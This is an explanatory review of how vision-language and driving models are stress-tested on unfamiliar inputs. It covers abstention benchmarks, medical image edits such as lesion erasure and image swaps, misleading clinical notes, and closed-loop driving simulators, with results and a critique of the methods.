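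The training data of GPT-4o and Gemini is secret, so Lin and colleagues use the models' accuracy to infer whether the selected questions are OOD for them. Both models lost significantly more accuracy on these questions than chance would explain, and their losses were similar in size to those of two open InternVL models. Lin and colleagues conclude that the questions are OOD for the closed models too. But the four models would also show similar losses if the questions were just difficult for all of them.

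OODBench answers the objection most directly by comparing its hard COCO pairs with a separate set of difficult examples, selected using an object detector's confidence. Only 206 of its 5,079 hard pairs, about 4%, were also in this set. Gemini lost 6 points on the detector-selected examples and 25 on OODBench's, while Qwen2.5-VL lost 32 and 18, respectively. Across nine models, the losses on the two sets were negatively correlated (r = −0.65, p = 0.059), although nine models are too few to establish this firmly.

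The comparison shows that OODBench measures something other than what confuses that detector. It doesn't rule out other kinds of difficulty, because Lin and colleagues didn't control for object size or how much of the object is visible. A better test would match each hard pair with an in-distribution pair of the same category, size and visibility, and measure the remaining gap.

The ID set might also have a problem. Lin and colleagues built it by "randomly pairing images and categories" and removing the flagged pairs. If some of those random pairs name objects that aren't in the photograph, part of the gap reflects the difference between finding an object and noticing that it is absent.

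OODBench is good evidence that these models often missed incidental objects in ordinary photographs, but much weaker evidence about how they handle unfamiliar inputs. It also leaves out video, severe weather, low light and specialist fields such as medicine.

### Knowing when not to answer

A model should say when an input doesn't contain the information a user needs, but it is of little use if it refuses whenever something looks odd. MMOOC tests both abilities with about 41,000 image-question pairs. Some are unanswerable, for example because they ask about an object that isn't there or something outside the frame. Others contain a distraction but can still be answered. A question might misstate where the photograph was taken and then ask how many dogs are in it.

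An unanswerable question isn't necessarily OOD in the sense of differing from the training data. MMOOC is relevant mainly because abstaining is one of the few protections available when a model receives an unfamiliar input.

Zhu and colleagues tested 18 models. On unanswerable questions, the score is the average of the refusal rate and a rating of the model's explanation. On answerable ones, it is the average of accuracy and a similar rating. Three other AI models supplied the ratings, and people agreed with the AI judges on 97% of refusal decisions and 89% of ratings in a sample of 2,000 responses. The table gives simple averages across categories for open-ended questions, out of 100:

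| Model | Unanswerable | Answerable despite a distraction |
|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 8 | 31 |
| GPT-4o | 47 | 73 |
| o1 | 52 | 71 |
| Qwen3.5-122B | 48 | 83 |
| Gemma-4-26B | 69 | 73 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 12 | 45 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 27 | 30 |

No model was best at both answering despite distractions and refusing. Qwen3.5-122B was much better than Gemma-4-26B at the first and much worse at the second. An approver would have to decide which kind of error is more harmful in the intended use.

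Question format also had a large effect. When the image lacked the spatial or physical information needed to answer, Gemma-4-31B scored 89 on multiple-choice questions and 35 on yes-or-no questions. Claude Opus 4.6 averaged 81 on answerable yes-or-no questions but 30 on open-ended ones, slightly below the much older LLaVA-1.5-7B. Claude's vision is unlikely to be as poor as LLaVA's, so its low score may reflect how it phrased its answers, or how readily it declined to answer, more than how well it sees.

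Four of the tested models also helped build the benchmark. GPT-4o, o1 and Qwen3.5-122B wrote questions, and Zhu and colleagues kept only those on which GPT-4o, o1 and o3 agreed on whether the question could be answered. People then reviewed the remaining questions. Helping to build the benchmark could give these models an advantage, so rankings that include them should be read with caution.

GPT-4o, o1 and o3 had apparently recognized most of the generated unanswerable questions as unanswerable during filtering, yet they scored only 42 to 52 when asked to answer such questions in open-ended form. A model may therefore be able to identify a question as unanswerable and still answer it. A developer could try adding a separate step to check whether a question is answerable before the model answers it, but would need to test whether that works in the product.

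Telling Qwen3-VL-8B to refuse when unsure improved its results on unanswerable questions but worsened them on answerable ones. A step-by-step prompt gave a better balance between the two. Fine-tuning Qwen3-VL-2B raised the rating of its explanations on unanswerable questions from 14.5 to 27, but its score on MMStar, a general test of image understanding, fell from 64.2 to 59.0.

### Adversarial training and natural variation

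Some developers try to make models more robust through adversarial training, which uses images with tiny changes chosen to cause errors. Jia, MaungMaung and colleagues (2026) audited 22 models in *Beyond Standard Benchmarks* and found that models trained this way did worse on unusual images that nobody had altered. Adversarially trained versions of CLIP averaged 34% on ImageNet-A, a set of such images, less than standard CLIP, although the two groups had similar accuracy on ordinary ImageNet photographs. An approver therefore cannot assume that adversarial training also helps a model with unusual images. SigLIP2, a newer model of the same general kind as CLIP, did best overall across classification, outlining objects and answering questions.

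The cause of the lower score is less certain. Some of the loss may come from fine-tuning in general. The adversarially trained models are fine-tuned copies of CLIP, and Wortsman and colleagues found that ordinary fine-tuning lowered CLIP's accuracy on ImageNet-A by 12 points. SigLIP2's advantage could also reflect training data that happened to include more images like those in the test.

ImageNet-A has the same selection problem as OODBench, because it contains only photographs that an older classifier got wrong. People still recognize about 90% of them, but a score of 34% on photographs selected this way is weak evidence of accuracy on the photographs a typical user would submit.

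The audit also used AI-generated pictures of animals, made from prompts such as "two green dogs wearing clothes stretching on a foggy day". Standard CLIP classified 38% of them correctly. A search procedure had evolved the prompts to cause as many errors as possible, so this test is closer to a deliberate attack than to natural variation.

### What has improved in newer models

Newer models have replaced nearly all of those tested in these studies, so the scores don't establish the limits of what current models can do. Zhang and colleagues tested GPT-4V, and the best-known model tested in OODBench is GPT-4o. Even the newest models in MMOOC, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6, have successors.

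Models have made clear progress on MMOOC. LLaVA-1.5-7B scored below 15 on all fifteen combinations of format and unanswerable category, while Gemma-4-26B scored between 28 and 87. Several newer open models also scored above 85 on open-ended questions with a misleading premise or a mismatched description, compared with 28 and 55 for LLaVA-1.5-7B. However, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 scored low, so newer or generally stronger models don't always do better on this test.

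An update can also make a model better for one use and worse for another, which a buyer looking only at overall accuracy could miss. On OODBench's hard set, InternVL2 had an overall accuracy of 59.1% and InternVL2.5 had 58.5%, but the newer version gained 15 points on COCO's everyday photographs and lost 15 on nuScenes' street scenes.

### What a benchmark drop means for one intended use

Suppose a warehouse wants a VLM to check camera images for people near forklifts. A 27-point drop on OODBench would be a good reason to test whether the model misses people at the edge of the image or partly behind shelves. It would also count against a developer's claim that the model is robust in general. If the developer offered two versions, their results on the relevant subset could help the warehouse decide which to test first.

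The warehouse can't tell from the drop how often the model will miss someone. OODBench deliberately collects pairs that are difficult for other models, and the warehouse doesn't know what share of its own images are like them. GPT-4o's recall was 96% on ID questions and 71% on the hard set. At those rates, overall recall would be 95% if 2% of the warehouse's images were hard and 86% if 40% were. The rates may be different in the warehouse, because it has different cameras and lighting, and its system might use another prompt or check several frames before raising an alarm.

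A small drop would be no more conclusive, because the benchmark might not include high-visibility jackets seen from above, or its images might closely resemble the model's training data.

The warehouse can get a more useful number by running the benchmark's test on its own images. Staff could randomly sample their footage, label 300 images that contain a person near a forklift, and run the exact system they plan to use on them. If it detected the person in 285 of them, recall would be 95%, with a 95% Wilson interval of 92–97% provided the images came from separate incidents. They could then add images of partly hidden people, reporting those results separately so that the deliberate selection doesn't distort the overall rate.

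## Stress tests on medical images

The warehouse's test on its own footage would show how often the system is right, but not what its answers depend on. In medicine, the question, the doctor's note or the type of scan can make one answer much more likely before anyone looks for signs of disease. A stress test deliberately alters, removes or degrades part of the input and records how the answer changes.

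### Why accuracy can't show that a model used the image

Suppose a model is tested on whether it can detect fluid around the lungs in 100 X-rays, and all 100 show it. A model that always answers "yes" scores 100% without using the images. Adding healthy patients would expose that model, but not one that relies on subtler clues, such as the symptoms in the doctor's note. The second model's accuracy stays high as long as symptoms and disease go together as they did in training, but it can fall sharply at a hospital where they don't.

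In *Vision-language models for chest radiography do not always need the image*, Lotfinia, Ziegelmayer and colleagues (2026) gave a language model 452 questions about chest X-rays without the X-rays. Every X-ray showed the finding named in the question, and the model answered 91.8% correctly, more than any of the VLMs that used the image. On 1,400 questions with a more even split between "yes" and "no" answers, the language model scored 46.4%.

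A more direct test keeps the question fixed and changes the image. Each way of doing this has a weakness:

| Change to the image | What a model that relies on the image should do | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Remove it | Decline to answer | Shows how the model guesses without an image, not how it answers with one |
| Swap it for another patient's | Give the answer that fits the new image | Everything else in the image changes too |
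| Erase the lesion (the area of abnormal tissue) | Stop reporting the finding | The edit may leave traces of itself or of the disease |

### Removing and swapping images

*The Illusion of Readiness* (Gu, Fu and colleagues, Microsoft Research, 2025) tested six models on multiple-choice questions that pair a short patient history with medical images. On 743 questions based on cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, GPT-5 scored 80.9% with the images and 67.6% without them. On 1,141 questions from *JAMA*, removing the images lowered its score only from 86.6% to 82.9%. A high score on the *JAMA* questions is therefore weak evidence that a model can interpret medical images.

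The team then picked 175 NEJM questions that clinicians agreed nobody could answer without the image. GPT-5 scored 66.3% with the image and 37.7% without it. Random guessing among the five options would give 20%. Much of GPT-5's advantage over guessing without the image seems to come from the answer options. When the team replaced all four wrong options with options from unrelated questions, its score without the image fell to 20%. With the image, the same change made the questions easier and raised its score to 90.9%.

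These scores don't show that GPT-5 would invent a diagnosis in a clinic, because the prompt told the models to reply only with one of the options. GPT-4o often refused anyway, which lowered its score to 3.4%, but refusing would be the safer response to a missing scan. Many of the NEJM questions are available online, so the models may have memorized some of them.

For 40 questions, Gu and colleagues replaced the image with one that made a previously wrong option correct. GPT-5's accuracy fell from 83.3% to 51.7%. They conclude that the models rely on learned pairings of images and answers, but acknowledge that the new images may have been harder to interpret. A model that ignored the image would have kept its old answer and scored close to zero, so GPT-5 was using the image in many cases. With 40 questions, the 95% interval around 51.7% is about 37% to 66%.

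Lotfinia and colleagues added a control that makes image swaps easier to interpret. They replaced each chest X-ray with one from a patient who had the opposite label for the finding, and separately with one from a patient who had the same label. If a model follows the finding, its answer should change in the first case and not in the second. Gemma-4-26B, an open model from Google, changed 54% of its correct answers when the label changed and 22% when it didn't. The 31-point difference shows that the model used the image, but it also kept nearly half of its correct answers when the new X-ray had the opposite label.

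Two other systems failed more completely. LLaVA-Med-7B, a medical model, answered "yes" to every question. Mistral-Small-4-119B changed 15% of its correct answers when the label changed and 14% when it didn't, so its answers varied with the image regardless of the disease. Each system fell into the same category on a second dataset, CheXpert, as on the first. On a balanced set of 200 cases, two radiologists scored 86% and 82%, while the AI systems scored between 50% and 73%.

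How much a model relies on the relevant part of an image can also vary with the type of image. When the team blacked out the area where radiologists had marked the finding, Gemma changed 72% of its correct answers on X-rays taken from back to front, the usual view for patients who can stand. On front-to-back X-rays, which are common at the bedside, it changed only 21%. The two groups had different mixes of findings, which may explain part of the gap. Still, a hospital that takes many bedside X-rays shouldn't assume that results from standing patients apply to those images.

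### Erasing the lesion

Swapping an X-ray also changes the patient's anatomy, the exposure and any tubes or wires. Gurram, Challagulla and colleagues (2026), in *Answers of vision-language models persist after lesions are erased from medical images*, changed only the lesion and its immediate edge. Their main test has 507 cases from public collections of colonoscopy images, chest X-rays, breast ultrasound, and MRI and CT scans. Of these, 219 show a lesion that experts had outlined. Each of the 219 appears in three versions:

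- **Original:** the unaltered image, on which the model should report the finding.
- **Erased:** software fills in the lesion to resemble the surrounding tissue, and the model should answer "absent" or refer the case to a person.
- **Control edit:** the same software fills in an area of the same shape elsewhere and leaves the lesion intact, so the model should still report the finding.

The other 288 cases are unedited images without a lesion. The control edit is there because a model might answer "absent" whenever it detects signs of editing. To separate this from a response to the missing lesion, the team calculates the evidence sensitivity gap (ESG):

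ESG = Pr(denied | erased) − Pr(denied | control edit),

where "denied" means that the model answered "absent" or referred the case. MedScope-4B, a small model that the team trained, denied the lesion on 198 of the 219 erased images (90.4%) and 32 of the 219 control edits (14.6%). Its ESG is 0.904 − 0.146 = 0.758.

A model that always answers "absent" has an ESG of 1 − 1 = 0, and one that always reports the finding has 0 − 0 = 0. A model that answers "absent" to every edited image also has an ESG of zero. But ESG doesn't measure how many lesions a model misses. A model that answers "absent" for 60% of erased lesions and 10% of intact ones has an ESG of 0.5, and so does one that answers "absent" for 90% and 40%. The second would miss four times as many lesions, so an approver also needs to know the share of lesion images that the model gets right.

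The team tested nine commercial models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. They were right on 83% to 89% of images with a lesion, counting both originals and control edits, but still reported the finding on 41% to 62% of erased images. These are the results for four of them and MedScope-4B:

| Model | Lesion images correct | Finding reported after erasure | Finding reported on lesion-free images | ESG |
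|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Argon | 87.4% | 41.1% | 9.0% | 0.470 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 85.6% | 52.1% | 23.3% | 0.342 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 88.6% | 58.9% | 27.8% | 0.306 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 86.8% | 61.6% | 27.8% | 0.269 |
| MedScope-4B | 84.9% | 9.6% | 7.6% | 0.758 |

Accuracy on lesion images barely separates the commercial models, while their responses to erasure differ by about 20 points.

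Something in the erased images, such as the organ, a visible instrument or remains of the lesion, must have contributed to these reports, because none of the nine models reported a finding when the team replaced 183 of the images with plain grey ones. All nine asked for a better image instead. The wording of the question mattered too. On average, the models reported 27% of erased polyps when asked about a polyp and 52% when asked about any abnormality, though a "yes" to the broader question could be right if something else in the image was abnormal. The team also tried warning three of the models to be cautious, showing them solved examples and raising their reasoning effort, but these models still reported at least 37% of erased lesions under every such condition.

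### Whether the lesions were really gone

Erasing a lesion from an image can leave other signs of the disease. A brain tumour can push nearby tissue out of place, and a breast mass can cast a shadow on an ultrasound image beyond its own outline. To check for such signs, a radiologist and a gastroenterologist read a sample of images without knowing which ones had been edited. They judged 20 of the 36 images with erased lesions to be free of the finding but still saw it in the other 16. The erasures therefore failed the team's preset standard, which in practice allowed no failures in 36.

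The nine commercial models reported the finding 65% of the time on the 16 images where a specialist still saw it, and some of those answers were presumably right. They reported it 43% of the time (95% interval 32–56%) on the 20 accepted images. Imperfect erasure therefore explains some of the reports but not most of them.

This evidence is still limited. Only one specialist judged each type of image, the gastroenterologist is a co-author, and more radiologists are still reading. In an earlier round, two trainee physicians both passed only 10 erased images, and the models reported the finding on 26% of them (interval 10–42%).

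MedScope-4B's low rate may come partly from missing visible disease. It reported the finding on only 1 of the 20 accepted images, where a low rate is correct, but also on only 3 of the 16 images where a specialist could still see signs of disease.

### What happened when a model trained on erased lesions

Gurram and colleagues built MedScope-4B from Qwen3.5-4B, an open VLM with an ESG of 0.338, by training it on images edited in the same way as the test images. After the first stage of training, models trained with the edited images had an average ESG of 0.741, compared with 0.279 for models trained without them.

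MedScope-4B probably learned, to a small extent, to recognize the editing software. On 125 cases, its ESG was 0.752 with the main editing tool and 0.640 to 0.664 with two tools not used in its training. But its answers depended mostly on whether the lesion was present. In a related test, a version from the first stage of training reported the lesion as absent in 87% of images where it had been erased, and in 7% after the team pasted the original lesion back in.

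The improvement didn't carry over to unedited colonoscopy images. The team used 103 pairs of frames, each with one frame that showed a polyp and one from the same video that didn't. The "natural ESG" is the share of polyp-free frames on which a model answers that there is no polyp, minus the share of polyp frames on which it gives the same answer. MedScope-4B gave that answer on 86.4% of the polyp-free frames and 62.1% of the polyp frames, so its natural ESG was 0.243, the same as before the extra training. Gemini 4 Argon's was 0.466. Erased images may make a model less likely to guess from the surroundings without teaching it to recognize more lesions, but the team didn't test this explanation.

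MedScope-4B did worse still on pneumothorax, a collapsed lung with air around it. In an external test set, it answered "absent" for all 48 X-rays that showed the condition, while Gemini 4 Argon detected it in 30 of them. MedScope-4B also missed it in another 100 such X-rays. Its first stage of training had included only four images of pneumothorax. Of about 7,000 chest X-ray examples, 54 included a question that named the condition, and the correct answer was "absent" for 80% of those. The validation set had no cases of pneumothorax, so it couldn't have revealed the problem. Adding training X-rays from 150 patients with pneumothorax and 150 without it raised the number detected to 53 out of 100, with 5 false alarms in 100 unaffected patients.

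A later variant, MedScope-4B-N, was also trained on about 3,600 unedited colonoscopy frames and 3,000 more chest X-rays. Its natural ESG was 0.612 on 116 pairs from a hospital not included in its training data, compared with 0.422 for MedScope-4B, 0.466 for Claude Opus 5.5 and 0.526 for Gemini 4 Argon. Its lead over Gemini could be due to chance. The team designed this variant after seeing the earlier failures but finalized the test at the new hospital before training the variant.

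On the external set, MedScope-4B-N, with the new data, got 61% of the lesion images right, compared with 48% for MedScope-4B, but it also reported lesions in 22% of the images from which they had been erased, up from 8%. Its results also varied with the training seed, as those of D'Amour and colleagues' models did. Three copies trained with different seeds found 54, 75 and 70 of the 100 collapsed lungs.

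The team also separated the effects of the two kinds of training data on the 103 colonoscopy pairs:

| Training data | Natural ESG |
|---|---|
| Neither edited images nor unedited pairs | 0.214 |
| Edited images only | 0.223 |
| Unedited pairs only | 0.563 |
| Both | 0.505 |

Unedited pairs accounted for essentially all of the gain. The fall from 0.563 to 0.505 is small enough to be chance.

### Whether edited images are too artificial

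Hospitals don't send AI systems images with erased lesions, so failures on these images might have little to do with practice. The nine commercial models reported a finding on 41% to 62% of erased images but on only 9% to 31% of unedited lesion-free ones. At the least, the 41–62% range should not be read as a false-alarm rate, even though some of the lesion-free images showed different body parts from the lesion images and may have been easier.

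Tests on unedited images still show a related weakness. On the 103 colonoscopy pairs, three leading commercial models failed to rule out a polyp on 21% to 32% of the polyp-free frames, either reporting one or asking for a better image. They also denied the presence of 29% to 36% of the real polyps. Lotfinia and colleagues also swapped real chest X-rays, and the systems that used them still kept about half of their originally correct answers when the label changed.

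The three commercial models also ranked in the same order on edited images as on the unedited colonoscopy pairs from both sources, with Gemini 4 Argon first, Claude Opus 5.5 second and GPT-6 Astra third. Three models are too few to establish a pattern, and GPT-6 Astra beat Claude Opus 5.5 on unedited X-rays for pneumothorax. MedScope-4B had the best ESG on edited images but a lower natural ESG than all three commercial models on the first set of colonoscopy pairs.

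Erasing the finding from an image seems useful for exposing a weakness in a model that hasn't trained on erased images. It's much less useful as proof that a developer has fixed the weakness, because training on similar edits can raise the score without improving performance on real patients. An approver should ask for unedited images of the same patients with and without the finding. These are hard to collect outside colonoscopy, where a single video contains both kinds of image.

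### Misleading notes and irrelevant history

Real medical records often contain outdated, irrelevant or incorrect text. *Multimodal Foundation Models Exploit Text to Make Medical Image Predictions* (Buckley, 2023) used 1,014 medical cases to test how text affects the reading of images. The models' accuracy rose with the amount of informative text, while people's accuracy didn't. Even a mild suggestion of a wrong diagnosis sharply reduced the models' accuracy on cases they could solve from the image alone. Gurram and colleagues reported that a misleading history cut one model's accuracy from 84% to 28%.

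Restrepo, Ktena and colleagues (2026), in *Medical Context Distorts Decisions in Clinical Vision Language Models*, asked models to classify 1,000 chest X-rays as normal or abnormal, with text from the patient's record. They then replaced either the text or the image with one from a patient with the opposite diagnosis and kept scoring against the original label:

| Input | GPT-5 accuracy |
|---|---|
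| Matching image and text | 83% |
| Text only | 83% |
| Image only | 67% |
| Original text, opposite image | 82% |
| Original image, opposite text | 18% |

A model that followed the text and ignored the image would be right 83% of the time with the original text and about 17% of the time with the opposite text. GPT-5's results match those figures almost exactly, even though it could get some information from the image alone. Gemini 3 Pro behaved nearly the same way.

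How serious this is depends on what the text was, and the paper describes it both as a radiology report and as clinical history. Relying on a report by a radiologist who has seen the X-ray is often sensible. But a system that does so can't independently check the radiologist's work, and it won't detect the error if someone attaches the wrong patient's report.

Restrepo and colleagues also added to the prompt up to five invented reports about unrelated matters, such as a knee X-ray. GPT-5's accuracy fell only from 86% to 84%, while that of MedGemma 1.5, a medical model from Google, fell from 85% to 71%. A hospital that automatically adds old records to the prompt would need to test the model with those records included, because results obtained without them may not apply.

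Evidence from other specialties is more limited. *Discordance Between Textual Reasoning and Visual Interpretation in Large Language Models* describes two deliberately difficult cases of low back pain, in which the history suggested one diagnosis and the scan was needed to find another. The models tended to identify the diagnosis suggested by the history but miss or misstate the one that required the scan.

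### The order of slices and answers

An MRI scan consists of many slices, which software can supply from top to bottom or from bottom to top. *Evaluating the Diagnostic Robustness of Vision-Language Models Under Visual and Textual Perturbations* (Khoramfar, Dousti and colleagues, 2026) tested whether this order affects a model's diagnosis. The researchers gave four models brain scans from 90 patients. Half had glioblastoma, a cancer that starts in the brain, and half had a cancer that had spread there from elsewhere. Tissue samples had confirmed every patient's diagnosis.

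Reversing the slices changed GPT-5.4's answer for 6% of patients on T1 scans with a contrast agent and 14% on T2 scans. MedGemma-27B was less stable despite its medical training, with changed answers for 24% and 49% of patients. Naming the two possible diagnoses in the opposite order changed even more of its answers, 59% and 68%.

These flip rates are partly due to the difficulty of the task. On the T2 scans, GPT-5.4 was right for only 52% of patients and MedGemma-27B for 48%, and a model that is close to guessing can change its answer easily. Some flips corrected an earlier mistake or replaced a diagnosis with "unsure". But reordering the two diagnoses changed 56% of the T2 answers that MedGemma-27B had got right.

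Khoramfar and colleagues then removed every slice that showed the tumour or the swelling around it. The models could answer "unsure", as a neuroradiologist did for all 30 reduced scans in a blinded check. On the contrast scans, Gemini 2.5 Pro still gave a definite diagnosis for 59% of patients, MedGemma-27B for 76% and GPT-5.4 for 27%. Explicitly telling GPT-5.4 to answer "unsure" when the evidence was insufficient lowered its rate to 20%. Together with the results for grey images in Gurram and colleagues' test, this suggests that models handle a missing image much better than an image that lacks the part needed for diagnosis.

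### Clues about where an image came from

A model can also use the image but rely on the wrong features in it, as Zech and colleagues' pneumonia classifier did when it learned to recognize the hospital. *What Do Medical Vision-Language Models Learn in Radiology?* looks for similar features in models that learn from both X-rays and reports. The researchers fitted a simple classifier to the numbers that a trained model uses to represent each X-ray. The classifier could predict which group of folders in the dataset the X-ray came from, even though the grouping has no medical meaning.

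The folders may reflect differences in equipment or record-keeping, but the dataset doesn't identify hospitals, so the experiment doesn't show that the model could recognize one. It also doesn't show that the model used this information in its diagnoses. Of the methods the study tested for removing these clues, the one that removed the most caused the largest loss of diagnostic performance, while a gentler one removed less and caused a smaller loss. Features that identify the source may overlap with features that help with diagnosis, so a developer who promises to remove all trace of the hospital should also report how this affected accuracy.

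The same study tested whether a model's learned links between images and reports hold up on a new dataset. After training on one dataset, the model had to find the report for each X-ray among 6,800 reports from another. The correct report was among its top ten choices for about 0.2% of X-rays, compared with 0.15% by chance. The test is strict because several reports can have equivalent text, but only one counts as correct. The model also did poorly on the dataset it was trained on, at about 0.25%, so distribution shift explains only part of the failure.

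A hospital could adapt the same-label swap to find out whether a model's answers depend on an image's source. It would collect X-rays from two scanners for patients with the same confirmed diagnosis and similar age and severity, then compare how often the model reports the disease for each scanner. A large difference would be a reason to investigate before approving the model.

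## Simulator tests of driving and robot models

A model that steers a car or moves a robot arm changes its own next input, whereas a model's answer about one X-ray doesn't affect the next patient's X-ray.

Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *LIBERO-PRO*, write this loop as

a_t ~ π(· | o_t, l),  s_{t+1} ~ P(· | s_t, a_t).

At step t, the model π chooses an action a_t based on its observation o_t and the instruction l. That action and the current state of the world, s_t, determine the probability of each possible next state. The next observation comes from the new state. The model succeeds if it reaches the goal within a set number of steps.

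### How errors compound

Suppose a task takes 100 steps and a robot has a 0.1% chance of a serious error at each one. If the errors are independent and any one of them ruins the task, the robot succeeds 0.999^100 ≈ 90% of the time. If someone bumps the camera and the chance of error rises to 0.5%, success falls to 0.995^100 ≈ 61%. A test of single steps would show accuracy falling only from 99.9% to 99.5%.

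Independence means that the chance of an error at each step doesn't depend on how earlier steps went. Real robots' errors aren't quite independent, and the robots can sometimes recover from them. A robot that recovered from half of its errors would succeed about 78% of the time at the higher error rate. But an error can also leave the arm in a position unlike any in its training demonstrations, where further errors are more likely and recovery is harder.

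### Open-loop and closed-loop tests

An open-loop test gives the model recorded scenes and checks its planned actions, for example by comparing them with what a human driver did. The plans never take effect, so a bad one does not affect the next scene. In a closed-loop test, the model's actions take effect, usually in a simulator. One widely used closed-loop test, Bench2Drive, has 220 routes of about 150 metres each in the CARLA driving simulator, according to *Judge, Then Drive* (2026).

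Open-loop tests can miss serious faults. *What Matters for Scalable and Robust Learning in End-to-End Driving Planners?* (2026) compared a driving model trained with and without artificial variation in its camera data. The model trained without it had 5.7 times as many infractions involving stationary objects in closed-loop driving, but its open-loop error was nearly the same. *GWMDriveVLA* (Fu, Guo and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier work in which a simple network that knew only the car's own motion did as well as camera-based planners on a popular open-loop test.

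Some papers inflate their scores by generating several plans and reporting the best, which they pick using the correct answer. A car on the road has to commit to one plan without knowing what will happen. On NAVSIM, which is scored out of 100, Fu and colleagues found that taking the best of six plans added 0.90 to 1.34 points, more than the 0.83 points that separated the five best earlier models.

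Closed-loop scores need checking too. *Comfortably Stuck* (Aghajanzadeh, Schwarzfischer and colleagues, 2026) found that Bench2Drive's comfort score mostly measured how long a car stood still, with a correlation of 0.97 between the two across eight models.

### Whether driving VLMs use the camera image

Some developers want VLMs to explain road scenes or recommend actions. To find out whether the answers depend on the images, Xie, Kong and colleagues (2025), in *Are VLMs Ready for Autonomous Driving?*, built DriveBench. They gave 12 VLMs questions about road scenes with clean images, with 15 kinds of corruption such as fog and lens dirt, and with entirely black images. Another language model graded the answers out of 100. GPT-4o's scores hardly depended on what it saw:

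| Task | Clean images | Corrupted images | Black images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Describing how objects are moving | 35.4 | 35.3 | 36.5 |
| Predicting what objects will do | 51.3 | 49.9 | 49.1 |
| Recommending an action | 75.8 | 75.4 | 73.2 |
| Predicting the car's own behaviour | 45.4 | 44.3 | 50.0 |

The grader gave credit for good explanations as well as correct answers, which could favour fluent guesses. But GPT-4o's accuracy on multiple-choice questions about moving objects didn't fall either. It was 59.0% with clean images and 59.5% with black ones, while people scored 93.3% with clean images. The questions often named the camera and the object's position in the frame, which can be enough to guess where the object is heading.

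Without the images, however, Qwen2-VL-72B's accuracy on the same questions fell from 60.0% to 23.5%. When Xie and colleagues mentioned the corruption in the question, accuracy fell for most models, partly because the models expressed more uncertainty. In a car with a dirty camera lens, expressing uncertainty may be safer than guessing correctly by luck.

Results from newer models are more mixed. *Towards Reliable Vision-Language Models for Autonomous Driving* (Mammen, Mammen and colleagues, 2026) tested five models under glare, fog, motion blur and lens occlusion. On questions about objects and their positions, glare cut Qwen3.5-9B's accuracy from 42.1% to 29.5%, so the model was clearly using the images. Its calibration error rose from 49.5 to 63.4 points because its confidence didn't fall to match its accuracy. On questions from French driving theory tests, no corruption changed any model's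 accuracy by more than 2.2 points, but the models scored only 46% to 56% even without corruption.

*Do VLMs Really Look at the Road?* (Gangisetty, Singh and Jawahar, 2026) tested six small open models on clear road photographs altered to show fog, rain or snow. The models changed their answers for between 13% and 39% of the altered images. These rates don't measure errors, because fog shouldn't change every answer. Most of the models failed more clearly on yes-or-no weather questions containing "not". Five scored between 37% and 52%, where guessing would give about 50%, and Qwen2.5-VL-7B scored 73%.

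### Driving with degraded cameras

VLA models plan the car's path directly, so a tester can check whether the path would hit something. In *Hidden Hazards*, Guo and Song (2026) added artificial lens dirt to recorded scenes with a vehicle, pedestrian or cyclist ahead. They placed the dirt either over the hazard or at the same height elsewhere in the image. Comparing the two placements separates the effect of hiding the hazard from the effect of damaging the image, as the control edit does in Gurram and colleagues' medical test.

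| Condition | AutoVLA, collision rate | Qwen-Drive, collision rate |
|---|---|---|
| Clean image | 16.1% | 2.4% |
| Dirt over the hazard | +4.8 points | +0.6 points |
| Dirt elsewhere | +0.7 points | −0.1 points |
| Fog | +4.1 points | +8.7 points |

AutoVLA didn't slow down when dirt covered the hazard. Among its plans that collided only with the dirt present, 92% went further than the plan for the clean image. Qwen-Drive did slow down, and the rise in its collision rate was small enough to be chance. Fog was much worse for Qwen-Drive in these scenes, but it had no significant effect on either model in a later set of about 600 scenes, so the fog result may not generalize.

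The test is open-loop, meaning other road users follow their recorded paths and the car cannot correct its plan, so these percentages aren't crash rates. Comparing the two placements is more informative than looking at either rate alone.

Guo and Song also found that their software could partly fix the problem by replacing badly degraded parts of the image, or the whole image, with the last clean one. In the later scenes, a version of it cut collisions with a hidden hazard from 25.6% to 21.5% for AutoVLA and from 13.4% to 7.3% for Qwen-Drive. But an old image can't show someone who has just stepped into the road, so the software can't replace a clean lens.

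A model's score on clean images does not reliably show how well it will perform on corrupted ones compared with other models. When Fu and colleagues added artificial snow, 17 of 55 pairs of models swapped places in the ranking. Halving the brightness of the images lowered AutoVLA's score from 89.5 to 80.4 points, but ReCogDrive-8B's only from 90.9 to 90.4. A small drop does not always mean that a model is robust. One version of the NoRD model lost little under corruption partly because it made little use of its camera.

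Training on degraded images helped with similar degradation. When Fu and colleagues trained a planner on blurred and darkened images, its average drop in score under those two conditions shrank from 2.20 points to 0.38, and its score on clean images did not fall. They also tested the planner from one training run under three conditions missing from the training data. Almost all of the improvement was under motion blur, the condition most like the blur in training.

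### Unfamiliar situations in a closed loop

A driving model can also fail when the image is perfectly clear but the situation is new. Gerstenecker, Geiger and Renz (2026), in *Fail2Drive*, built 100 pairs of routes in CARLA. Each pair has the same location and traffic, but one route contains something absent from the standard simulator, such as an animal crossing instead of a pedestrian. These are the success rates for four of the seven models and for a rule-based driver that receives exact information from the simulator:

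| Driver | Familiar routes | Changed routes |
|---|---|---|
| SimLingo (VLA model, one camera) | 79.3% | 55.0% |
| HiP-AD (six cameras) | 70.7% | 56.7% |
| TransFuser++ (cameras and lidar) | 78.5% | 61.1% |
| PlanT 2.0 (exact object positions) | 85.0% | 58.0% |
| Rule-based driver | 97.0% | 95.3% |

The rule-based driver's results show that the changed routes were drivable. PlanT 2.0 gets the position of every object from the simulator, but it still did very badly when trucks, vans or hay bales blocked the whole road and it needed to stop and wait, so better perception alone wouldn't solve the problem.

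The most extreme test put a large wall across the road, usually with a picture of a road printed on it. The scores of the four models in the table fell from nearly perfect to zero. TransFuser++ failed too, even though its lidar, which measures distance with laser light, could detect the wall. Such walls are rare on real roads, but the result suggests the model hadn't learned to treat every solid object in its path as an obstacle.

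Later systems score higher on Fail2Drive. *ROSE-Drive* (2026) reports that the driving model AutoMoT succeeded on 64% of routes by itself and 89% with added software that selects driving tasks as conditions change. The developers had extended that software to handle the benchmark's unusual conditions. The result shows that developers can fix known weaknesses, but it gives much less evidence of how the system would handle a new kind of obstacle.

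### Which changes make robot arms fail

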